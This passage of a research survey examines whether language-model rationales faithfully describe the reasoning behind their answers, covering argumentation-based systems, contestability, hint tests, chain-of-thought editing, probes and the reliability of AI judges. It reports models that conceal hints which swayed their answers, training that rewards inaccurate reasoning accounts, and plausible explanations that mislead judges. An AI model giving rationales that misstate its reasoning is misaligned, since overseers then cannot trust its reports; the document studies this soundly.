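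The confidence may also be badly calibrated. A well-calibrated model is, for example, right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. Suppose a model is 99 per cent confident in a group of predictions but right about only 60 per cent of them. An explanation of one of these predictions is dialectically unfaithful if it presents the serious evidence against the prediction, but faithful if it suppresses that evidence. A rationale therefore scores better under this property when it reproduces the model's overconfidence, even though a reader would be better off with the objections.

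A match with the model's confidence is also weak evidence that a rationale gives the model's real reasons. Suppose a model marks nearly every claim containing "fall apart" as false, with 90 per cent confidence. A rationale full of invented engineering arguments is still dialectically faithful if those arguments have high base scores and no strong attackers. Definition 11 takes the base scores as given, so whoever assigns them can often produce a match.

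A mismatch is more informative. If a model is 99 per cent confident but its rationale contains a strong, unanswered objection, either the confidence is unjustified or it is based on something the rationale omits.

### Argumentative LLMs

The match between strength and confidence is automatic if the argument graph itself produces the verdict. Freedman and colleagues built such a system, called ArgLLM, which works in three steps:

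1. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In the deeper version, it also writes an argument for and an argument against each of these, which makes seven nodes including the claim.
2. The model gives each argument a base score. The claim gets either a neutral 0.5 or a score from the model.
3. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's final strength. The verdict is "true" if it exceeds 0.5.

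The language model Mixtral classified as false the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, both when answering directly and after step-by-step reasoning. Within ArgLLM, Mixtral scored an argument for the claim at 0.85 and one against it at 0.70. The claim's final strength was 0.75, which made the verdict "true". But by the DF-QuAD formula, these arguments would raise a neutral claim only from 0.5 to 0.575. To reach 0.75, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so most of its final strength came from a starting score for which the graph contains no reasons.

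The experiments suggest that this is typical. Freedman and colleagues used three datasets of 500 claims each, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical exams. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, averaged over the seven language models they tested on all three datasets.

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
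|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72.4 | 66.4 | 60.4 |
| Model's stated confidence | 72.4 | 65.4 | 59.1 |
| Chain of thought | 74.3 | 67.7 | 62.3 |
| ArgLLM, neutral claim, 2 arguments | 66.6 | 59.6 | 55.1 |
| ArgLLM, neutral claim, 6 arguments | 67.4 | 61.4 | 55.9 |
| ArgLLM, scored claim, 2 arguments | 73.6 | 66.1 | 58.1 |
| ArgLLM, scored claim, 6 arguments | 72.9 | 65.3 | 58.0 |

Freedman and colleagues describe ArgLLM's performance as comparable to chain of thought. That is fair for the versions in which the model scores the claim, although they do slightly worse on average. These versions score the claim with the same prompt that is used to get the model's stated confidence, so comparing the two results shows what the arguments contribute. Across all three datasets, adding two arguments raises the average from 65.7 to 66.0 per cent. When the claim is given a neutral score instead,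 so that the verdict depends entirely on the arguments, the average is only 60.4 per cent.

ArgLLM also needs more requests to the model. Six arguments take six requests to write and six to score, whereas a direct question takes one. Switching to quadratic energy made little difference to accuracy. With one argument on each side of a neutral claim, the two semantics always give the same verdict, because the stronger argument determines it under both.

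A newer model did not remove the gap. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested ArgLLM with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 2,186 questions about the outcomes of debates, such as which side won over the audience or whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case. Starting from a neutral claim, ArgLLM got 65.7 per cent right with two arguments and 64.6 per cent with six, compared with 74.4 per cent for direct prompting. (Winning a debate is of course different from being right.)

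Han and colleagues' own system was right in 78.4 per cent of cases. It writes arguments from the viewpoints of the actual speakers and takes the claim's starting score from a separate model that outputs probabilities. That model alone was right in 77.0 per cent of cases, and the system's accuracy fell to 74.8 per cent when it started from a neutral score. The argument graph helped most when the starting score was close to 0.5. When the separate model was at least 80 per cent confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

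They also found a fault in how ArgLLM scores arguments. Its prompt combines an argument's truth and its relevance to the claim in one number, so a true but irrelevant argument can get the same score as a relevant but false one. Their system assesses truth and relevance separately and multiplies the argument's strength by a weight for its link to the claim. Merging the two assessments reduced accuracy from 78.4 to 76.7 per cent.

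### Contesting a verdict

The main argument for such systems is that people can correct them. A decision is contestable in this sense if a user can change an argument or a score and the output changes in a predictable direction. A user who tells a chatbot that its third point is wrong has no such guarantee, since the chatbot may ignore the correction or change its answer for some other reason.

Freedman and colleagues define this for trees of arguments. An argument is "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. They require two properties:

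- Base score contestability: raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never raises it.
- Argument relation contestability: adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never raises it.

They prove that DF-QuAD has both. In the turbine tree, the path from the failed inspection to the claim has one attack and one support, so the inspection is a con argument. A user can therefore lower its score without weakening the claim.

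In one example, ArgLLM wrongly labelled a claim false because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. The argument contained a fallacy, and lowering its score to 0.5 changed the verdict to "true".

"Never lowers" includes cases where the strength stays the same. Under DF-QuAD, two attackers with a strength of 1 have a combined strength of 1, so a user who removes one of them does not change the claim's strength. Quadratic energy satisfies stricter versions of both properties, which rule this out.

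Contestability lets users change the verdict by changing an argument's score, but it doesn't ensure that their corrections are right. A user who wrongly raises the score of a false argument moves the verdict as reliably as one who spots a fallacy and lowers that argument's score.

### ArgEval

With ArgLLM, a correction affects only one claim, and the same mistake can recur in the next one. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, which builds its arguments once and reuses them for every case. The paper tests ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

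A language model reads clinical guidelines, lists the possible treatments, and writes a tree of arguments for and against each one. Every argument has a base score and a formal condition for when it applies. One argument against surgery, for example, applies if the tumour involves critical areas of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of daily functioning. For each new patient, the model only extracts facts from the case description. A program then removes the arguments whose conditions are not met, and DF-QuAD calculates a score for each treatment.

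The test covered nine treatments for 360 invented patients, one for each combination of age, tumour location, sex and two clinical measures. An algorithm, which an oncologist helped design and reviewed, labelled each treatment "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended". The table shows how often the systems' scores matched the labels. The ranges cover different settings, and the last column gives the amount of text generated with either language model.

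| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 87.8% | 86.3% | 5.4–6.6 million |
| ArgLLM, adapted to treatments | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% | 19.9–25.8 million |
| ArgEval | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% | 0.6–2.3 million |

ArgEval needs by far the least computation, but its accuracy depends heavily on the settings, because a fault in a general tree affects every patient. Its best result is slightly above direct prompting for Qwen3-30B and below it for gpt-oss-20b, and even this overstates its accuracy, because it is the best of eight settings on the test cases. Letting the model score the treatment itself usually made ArgEval worse, whereas letting it score the claim had helped ArgLLM. Dejl and colleagues suggest that a treatment that scores highly in general may still be wrong for a particular patient.

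The matching rule is also lenient. Scores from 0.5 to 1 match "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 match "maybe recommended", and 0 to 0.5 match "not recommended". If the ranges include their endpoints, a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every label. The scores are also meant to help rank treatments by suitability, so Dejl and colleagues measured ranking quality too, and the best versions of all three methods did well.

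They call a method globally contestable if correcting its visible reasoning for one case can improve its results on others. To demonstrate this, they examined one patient for whom a version of ArgEval with middling results had ranked two unsuitable treatments above a suitable one. They adjusted the base scores of the arguments about one radiotherapy regimen and clarified the descriptions of two facts relevant to surgery. The match rate across all patients rose from 80.1 to 87.8 per cent.

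A correction based on one patient produced about 250 more correct labels out of 3,240. The corrected total is only about three labels higher than direct prompting achieved with the same language model. The researchers chose the case and knew the right answer, so the result shows what a good correction can do but does not measure how often doctors would make one. A bad correction would spread to other patients just as widely.

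### Where the scores come from

One objection to all these systems is that a language model still writes the arguments and chooses the base scores, and nobody can see why it gave one argument 0.9 and another 0.6. If the model is biased against a claim, it can score the supporting arguments low, and DF-QuAD will then compute a biased verdict with a clear derivation. The objection is strongest when the model also scores the claim itself, because that score has a large effect on the verdict and no argument supports it.

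Freedman and colleagues reply that the graph faithfully explains how the arguments and scores lead to the verdict, much as the rules in a decision tree explain its output. They are right, and chain of thought offers no such guarantee. A reader can recalculate the result, find the score that decided it, and challenge that score. But the guarantee does not cover how the model arrived at the arguments and scores.

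Some newer systems determine the strengths differently. *ART* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a tournament in which a separate language model compares each supporting argument with each attacking one. This may suit the particular arguments better, but it makes the only transparent step opaque.

*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) keeps DF-QuAD and trains the model to produce scores that lead to correct verdicts. It also starts every claim at a neutral 0.5, which removes the unexplained score, and adds the verdict "uncertain" for strengths near the middle. The system did better than earlier argumentative systems on two datasets and was competitive with direct prediction. However, the verdict can be correct even when the scores are wrong, because overrating one supporting argument can cancel out underrating another. An additional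 penalty for scoring paraphrases differently makes the scores more consistent, but not necessarily correct.

ArgEval answers the objection better because it fixes its arguments and scores before processing any patient's case. The model cannot adjust them to suit a conclusion about a particular patient, and experts can review them once for all patients. In the glioblastoma test, for example, a patient's sex should make no difference to the treatment. A reader can check this in ArgEval by searching the conditions for any mention of sex, whereas checking it with direct prompting requires comparing many outputs. The remaining risk is that the patient's sex could influence the other facts the language model records during the extraction step, when it reads the whole case description.

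## Whether a rationale describes the model's reasoning

A rationale can have every formal property and still be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against having people rate faithfulness, because raters cannot see the model's reasoning process and can only judge plausibility, which is how convincing the text is. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge a rationale's faithfulness would not need the rationale. They also advise against using the correct answers to evaluate faithfulness, since wrong predictions need faithful explanations too.

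*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness more exactly. An explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they lead to the output. It does not have to list every calculation inside the model.

### A flawless proof that describes nothing

Imagine a fact-checking system with two parts. The first looks up claims in a table and returns the verdict stored there. When someone enters "A daffodil can live for more than two years", it returns "true". The second receives the claim and the verdict and writes a rationale: "Daffodils are perennial. Perennial plants live for at least three years. So a daffodil can live for more than two years."

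This rationale is coherent and valid, both premises are relevant, and neither is redundant. But the table contains nothing about perennials, and it would return the same verdict however long they lived. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss real systems that similarly use a separate component, trained on human examples, to write explanations of a model's decisions. That training favours plausible explanations but does not guarantee that they are faithful.

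Now imagine another system that stores the two premises, derives the claim from them and prints the derivation. It returns the same verdict with the same rationale, which in this case is faithful. This leads to a general argument:

1. Whether a rationale has a formal property depends only on its text, the input and the prediction.
2. Two systems can return the same prediction and the same text for the same input, even though the text is faithful to only one of them.
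3. So no formal property, or combination of formal properties, can establish that a rationale is faithful.

Both systems could report a confidence of 100 per cent, which would answer the objection to the first premise that dialectical faithfulness also depends on the model's confidence. A designer could define the arrows in a deductive explanation to mean "led the model to infer". Checking an arrow would then require evidence about the model, so the property would no longer be purely formal.

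The second premise conflicts with what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They find that many tests of faithfulness rely on this assumption, but they do not endorse it. A table that matched the other system on every claim that system can handle would be a counterexample. The argument needs only one claim on which the systems agree, so a smaller table is enough. We could then tell the systems apart by entering a claim that the table lacks. Tests of faithfulness work in a similar way, by changing something and observing how the model responds.

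Language models can partly resemble the table. Barez and colleagues describe an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, added 36 and 59. Internally, the model used a kind of lookup for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, as well as features that calculated. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is correct, but the description leaves out the lookup.

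Many researchers nevertheless rely on rationales to describe a model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7 per cent of them, a method or safety argument depended on the chain of thought faithfully describing the model's computation.

### Faithful reports of bad reasoning

An invalid rationale can be faithful. If a model marks nearly every claim containing "fall apart" as false, the rationale "The claim contains the words 'fall apart', so it is false" accurately describes its reasoning. The inference is invalid, but a developer would learn more from it than from a sound argument about wind turbines that the model didn't use.

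Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful explanation can be unsound, because the model itself can reason incorrectly. But they contradict this by listing soundness among four criteria they call jointly necessary for faithfulness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) avoids the contradiction by treating faithfulness and validity as separate targets.

A formal defect can still indicate that a rationale leaves out part of the model's reasoning. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and gets the correct perimeter. The 13 did not come from the written calculation, so the rationale omits a step that affected the answer.

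### Changing the input

If adding a word to the input changes the prediction, a faithful rationale for the new prediction should presumably mention that word. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) builds a test on this idea. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicts "neutral" and explains that not all men are tall. When the researchers add "blue" before "suit" in the hypothesis, the model changes its prediction to "contradiction", but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", does not mention the added word.

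They tested small models based on T5 on three datasets. For the worst-performing model on each dataset, they found an insertion of this kind for between 37 and 59 per cent of the test items. These figures depend on how hard one searches for a word that causes a failure, so they don't estimate how many ordinary explanations are unfaithful. An added word can also change the prediction indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the input. And a rationale can pass by mentioning the added word without giving it a role in the explanation, as "The man in the blue suit is not tall" does with "blue".

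Newer studies often add a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and check whether a model that switches to B mentions the hint. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent in a study by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025). They also cite a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which had no comparable training in reasoning. The difference between the two DeepSeek-R1 figures suggests that the result depends considerably on the test.

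Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a rationale which omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They generated 128 answers per question and, using only the answers that followed the hint, estimated the chance that at least one of *k* answers mentions it. For the small model Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90 per cent for *k* = 16. They take such increases with *k* as evidence that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

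This is weak evidence about any single rationale. If each answer had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 90 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). A user normally sees only one answer. The language model that checked for mentions was also unreliable, with a precision of 36 per cent and a recall of 31 per cent.

Their second experiment is more informative. It measures how much the reasoning itself passes on the influence of the hint:

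indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

Here *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, *x* is the question without the hint, *c* is the reasoning written without the hint, and *c*ₕ is the reasoning written with it. If *p* is 0.10 with *c* and 0.40 with *c*ₕ, the indirect effect is 0.30. For the professor hint, the effect was statistically significant for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint.

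So these texts had some influence on the model's answers. But a text can influence an answer without explaining why the model gave it. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write one-sided arguments, and those arguments lead it to answer B, a reader who sees only the arguments does not know that the professor's opinion affected the answer.

### Treating the rationale as a formula

A rationale also implies how the model should label inputs that it does not mention. In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2023) read each explanation as a relation between two phrases, *A* and *B*. They use this relation to write a new hypothesis and work out which label the model should give it.

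| Original label | Explanation | Phrase in the new hypothesis | Expected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | *A* is the same as *B* | *B* instead of *A* | Entailment |
| Contradiction | *A* is not *B* | *B* instead of *A* | Entailment |
| Neutral | *A* does not imply *B* | *A* | Entailment |
| Neutral | *A* does not imply *B* | *B* | Neutral |

The method uses free logic, which allows statements that are neither true nor false and can therefore represent "neutral". In one example, the premise is a photograph and the hypothesis is "There are people playing the piano." The label is "contradiction", and the explanation is that the people are playing woodwind instruments, not the piano. The new hypothesis is "There are people playing woodwind instruments." If the model also labels this a contradiction, its explanation does not fit its behaviour.

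Logic alone does not justify the rule for contradictions. If the people in the photograph are playing violins, "A piano is not a trumpet" is a true explanation of the same form, but replacing "piano" with "trumpet" in the hypothesis produces another contradiction. Sia and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the explanation is sufficient for the label. A failure may therefore mean that the explanation is too weak, that the program rewrote the hypothesis badly, or that the model does not follow its stated reason.

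To validate their scores, they measured how well the scores separated cases where the model agreed with people about the new hypothesis from cases where it did not. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, the results ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the label and the version of the score. These results exclude items for which people disagreed with the expected label. With those items included, the results were negative.

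Even a perfect result would show only that a model's answers fit its explanation. The lookup table would pass if it contained the right verdicts for both hypotheses. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) raises this problem for behavioural tests in general. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the same paper found that different tests gave different results on the same data.

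### Editing the chain of thought

Chain-of-thought reasoning comes before the answer, so researchers can change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about an imaginary people, 30 per cent of whom own a television. Of these owners, 24 per cent have at least four. The model correctly multiplies the two figures and chooses 7.2 per cent. When the researchers change 24 to 20 in the reasoning and let the model continue, it calculates 6 per cent, which is not among the options, and chooses 4.67 per cent.

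The model evidently used the written number. In a related test, the researchers cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer immediately. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent on three sets of science questions. On the easiest science questions, the model was right 96 per cent of the time without any reasoning, so there was little for the reasoning to change. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* therefore questions the measure, which may partly track how well a model does without reasoning.

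Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in a correct reasoning chain, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. The table shows what Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, did in 21,238 such continuations.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before editing | Ignored the error | Openly corrected it | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
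| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model relied on the text more when the task was harder for it. This fits the suggestion in METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that we should think of a chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a narrative, since a scratchpad is most useful for difficult work. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.)

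The exact percentages are less certain. The split between ignoring and correcting an error depends heavily on the instructions given to the language model that classified the continuations. When people checked one group of BBH continuations that had been labelled as following the error, they changed 40 per cent of the labels to "ignored". The kind of error probably matters too, although Jia and Mu attribute nearly all the explained variation to difficulty. The model followed 64.5 per cent of altered numbers on BBH's multi-step arithmetic, but misleading sentences misled the model only 18.6 to 24.2 per cent of the time on the computational tasks that include this arithmetic.

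If a model gives the same answer after someone edits its reasoning, the reasoning may still have been faithful. A model that corrects an inserted error by writing "Wait, the problem says 3, not 7" has recorded exactly what it did. Jia and Mu found that a small model specially trained in reasoning followed fewer errors, which partly reflects such corrections. A model may also have several ways to reach the same answer. If someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning, it can still recall that the square root of 144 is 12, even if it had used the deleted step before.

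If editing the rationale changes the model's answer, that doesn't prove the rationale is faithful either. The edited text may be so unlike the model's own writing that the model responds unpredictably. Even if the model follows every written step, the text may omit why the model chose those steps. Jia and Mu therefore claim to test only how the text affects the answer, not whether it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

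Studies of the model's internal activity address the second matter more directly. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a result by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained simple classifiers, called probes, on this activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes could predict whether it would use a hint, and they were as accurate as a language model that read the entire chain of reasoning. The information was therefore already available inside the model. Probes applied after the reasoning were more accurate than the language model, so even the complete text left out something detectable inside the model.

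Training seems to affect how faithfully a model's rationale describes its reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study of 12 open models by Young, in which faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and depended more on the training method than on the model's size. It also cites evidence that rewarding a model only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Such training rewards an inaccurate description of the reasoning as much as an accurate one if both lead to correct answers equally often.

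### Predicting the model's other answers

If a rationale reveals what a model's decisions depend on, it should help us predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the case and the answer, and predicts what the first model will say about another patient who differs in at most two recorded characteristics. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

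gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it closes 9 of the 30 points between the original accuracy and 100 per cent, a gain of 30 per cent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, the models' average gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped human participants, although how much they helped depended on how the researchers constructed the new cases.

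This test has an advantage over hint tests, which can use only the cases in which the hint changes the answer. Mayne and colleagues point out that such cases become rarer as models improve. Changing a patient's relevant characteristics should still change even a very good model's answer.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained self-knowledge by replacing them with explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. Average gains for five model families were 30.2 to 35.9 per cent with a model's own explanations and 28.0 to 33.2 per cent with the replacements. The models' own explanations produced larger gains in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is evidence of self-knowledge, but explanations from models with no access to the original model's reasoning still produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Different models may weigh the same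 characteristics in similar ways.

For each model, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, a car could either continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle sounds reasonable, and only the second case shows that it did not determine the model's choice.

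The average gain also varied by subject, from 6.0 per cent for such dilemmas to 42.8 per cent for diabetes. This variation supports Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and inputs. They argue that every explanation simplifies and so will fail somewhere, and that a single counterexample is therefore weak evidence of whether an explanation is accurate enough to use.

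A high gain would not prove that an explanation describes the model's process. Someone who had studied the lookup table could write general rules that predict its verdicts, although the table does not apply any rules. Randomness in a model's answers also limits the possible gain, even if its explanations are faithful. Mayne and colleagues estimated that limit at 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B, but its actual gain was 35.6 per cent, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

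### What structure adds

A deductive explanation can make tests of faithfulness more exact because each arrow can stand for a separate claim about the model. If the arrows in the daffodil rationale mean that the model relied on both premises together, removing either premise should change the verdict. If a rationale gives two independent reasons, removing one should leave the verdict unchanged, but removing both should change it. An unchanged verdict after one removal is evidence against the first structure but not the second. With a plain list of statements, an evaluator does not know which result to expect. The test requires a structure that distinguishes linked premises from independent reasons, which Kotonya and Toni's binary relation cannot do.

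The structure of a rationale can also change how a model reasons. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compared ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning with methods that split a question into smaller ones. When the reasoning was corrupted, models changed their answers most often if they had answered the smaller questions separately, and least often if they had used an ordinary chain of thought. This shows that models depended more on the written steps when they split the question up, but not that the steps are a complete account of their reasoning.

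Calculating the answer from the rationale's structure, as Argumentative LLMs do with their graphs, gives the strongest guarantee of faithfulness. If a solver derives "true" from two premises about daffodils, the derivation is faithful to what the solver did. Nwadike and colleagues recommend similar records for other systems, such as programs an evaluator can run and tool-use logs she can replay. By replaying a log, she can confirm that a search returned certain documents, but she can't learn why the model searched for them.

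Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a claim that a method is interpretable by design must be tested like any other claim. A language model could retrieve the verdict "true" first, as the lookup table does, and then write premises from which the solver can derive it. The solver would use those premises, but they would have played no part in the model's choice of verdict.

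## How reliably people and models judge these properties

Even when a property is defined exactly, someone has to judge whether a particular text has it. A program can check a finished graph for cycles, but most other properties depend on what sentences mean, and people often disagree about that. Raters disagreed in the PUBHEALTH study, and so did the specialists who classified explanations by validity.

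### Kinds of judge

Researchers use four main kinds of judge: human annotators who follow written instructions, NLI models that compare the earlier steps of a trace with the next one, process reward models that score each step, and general language models prompted to assess the text. Developers train some process reward models on steps that people have marked as right or wrong, and others on how likely a model is to reach the correct answer if it continues from a given step.

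Researchers can test a judge on texts with known faults. They can have people mark the first wrong step in real solutions, as in the benchmark ProcessBench, or plant faults in sound solutions, as in PRMBench. Another test is to have a model write several solutions, let the judge pick one, and check whether the chosen solution's answer is correct. This requires no labels for individual steps, but a judge can do well by recognising correct answers even when the reasoning behind them is bad.

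### Four criteria and one judge

Lee and Hockenmaier's 2025 survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, groups the many criteria in use into four categories. The last column of the table gives the formal property nearest to each.

| Criterion | Question about a step | Nearest formal property |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Is it true according to the question and the evidence? | True premises, as soundness requires, but checked only against the evidence |
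| Validity | Does it follow from earlier steps, or at least not contradict them? | Step-by-step validity or, on the weaker reading, freedom from contradiction |
| Coherence | Have earlier steps stated everything it relies on? | No missing premise |
| Utility | Does it help to reach the correct answer? | Evidential support for the true answer, relevance and non-redundancy |

A step that gives the year of Einstein's death as 1965 is ungrounded if the evidence gives it as 1955. It is also invalid if earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76.

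Lee and Hockenmaier's four criteria don't include circularity, attacks or dialectical strength. They treat faithfulness as part of coherence, because they consider an answer unfaithful if the earlier steps do not support it. A lookup table that prints a flawless proof would pass that test, even though the proof played no part in producing the answer.

In published results on REVEAL, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, how well a judge assessed groundedness was only weakly related to how well it assessed validity. An NLI model did well on groundedness but was more than 10 points behind prompted language models on validity. This is a reason not to use an ordinary NLI model to check inferences, although several established metrics do.

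On PRMBench, judges that were good at finding contradictions between steps were also good at finding missing premises. Skill at finding invalid steps was less closely related to skill at picking solutions with correct answers (*R*² = 0.69). Reward models trained to predict correct answers were much worse at finding invalid steps than models trained on step labels, even when both started from the same language model.

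These correlations compare judges, so they may partly reflect that some judges are better models overall. A judge can be equally good at finding contradictions and missing premises even if the two faults rarely occur in the same text. An evaluator might therefore use one judge for both properties, but still needs to score each one separately.

### Rubrics and ratings of argument quality

Breaking an overall verdict into yes-or-no questions should help people agree. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) does this with a rubric inspired by those teachers use for essays. An explanation counts as a "commentary" if it contains an action (here, choosing an answer) and a reason. It becomes a "justification" if it adds evidence, and an "argument" if it also includes emotional appeals or qualifiers. A good commentary must pass six tests, including grammar and conciseness. A good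 justification must also have plausible evidence, and a good argument must make the writer's stance clear.

The accompanying dataset, CUBE, contains about 26,000 explanations that people and six language models wrote for four kinds of multiple-choice question. Two experts rated 920 of them. Their agreement was 0.86 for the type of explanation and 0.88 for the individual tests, on a measure that Galvan-Sosa and colleagues designed to penalise larger differences more heavily. But most of the explanations were justifications, so two raters could often agree just by choosing that label. The researchers noticed that language models favoured it, and designed a second measure to allow for this. GPT-4o, which best matched the experts, scored 0.84 for type on the first measure and 0.48 on the second.

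The most common fault in the language models' explanations was wordiness. In one example, an explanation correctly identifies an appeal to emotion but counts as bad because it repeats details from the question about sheep's brains and Brussels sprouts. The rubric makes this fault especially prominent because a rater who finds an explanation wordy labels it a bad commentary and stops, so excellent evidence cannot improve its label. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric does not directly assess the quality of the reasoning.

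Argumentation researchers use broader qualities. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested 12 open models on three of them:

- Cogency: the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion.
- Effectiveness: the argument can persuade its audience.
- Reasonableness: the argument helps to resolve the disagreement, for instance by answering counterarguments.

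The models compared pairs of arguments on the same topic, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. The Bradley–Terry model then converted these choices into a ranking. In it, an argument of strength γᵢ beats one of strength γⱼ with probability γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ), so an argument of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four.

The best model, Llama-70B, agreed with the human choice in 52.9 per cent of 13,952 comparisons. Random answers agreed in 35.8 per cent, and the most common answer agreed in 46 to 48 per cent, depending on which quality was judged. The rank correlation between the model's ranking and the human one was 0.48. Ocampo and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate because their κ was 0.493. However, their κ for random answers was 0.286, when a measure corrected for chance should be about 0. Randolph's κ for 52.9 per cent agreement with three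 possible answers is 0.29.

Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so the human choices are uncertain and it is unknown how often two people would have agreed. The models were fairly consistent, changing at most 7.75 per cent of their answers across three runs, but they could have repeated the same mistakes each time.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) found that assessing quality was the hardest of five argumentation skills for language models. GPT-4.1, an older model but the best of the eleven tested, had an average F1 score of 0.477 on quality, compared with 0.560 on recognising patterns of reasoning and 0.664 on tasks such as identifying which side an argument takes. Larger models were only slightly better than smaller ones at assessing quality, and in two of the four model families they were worse when the prompt contained no examples. Asking a model whether one statement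 in a rationale contradicts another is therefore safer than asking how cogent the whole rationale is.

### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

A coherent rationale can make a judge accept a wrong answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 language models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The main test used 84 correct and 96 incorrect answers and varied only the accompanying text, which was either absent, a plain justification, a chain of thought, or an argument rewritten with one of 41 persuasion techniques. The table gives the averages across the judges.

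| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Deliberate persuasion had no more effect than a plain justification. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3 per cent, because the judges also accepted more correct answers.

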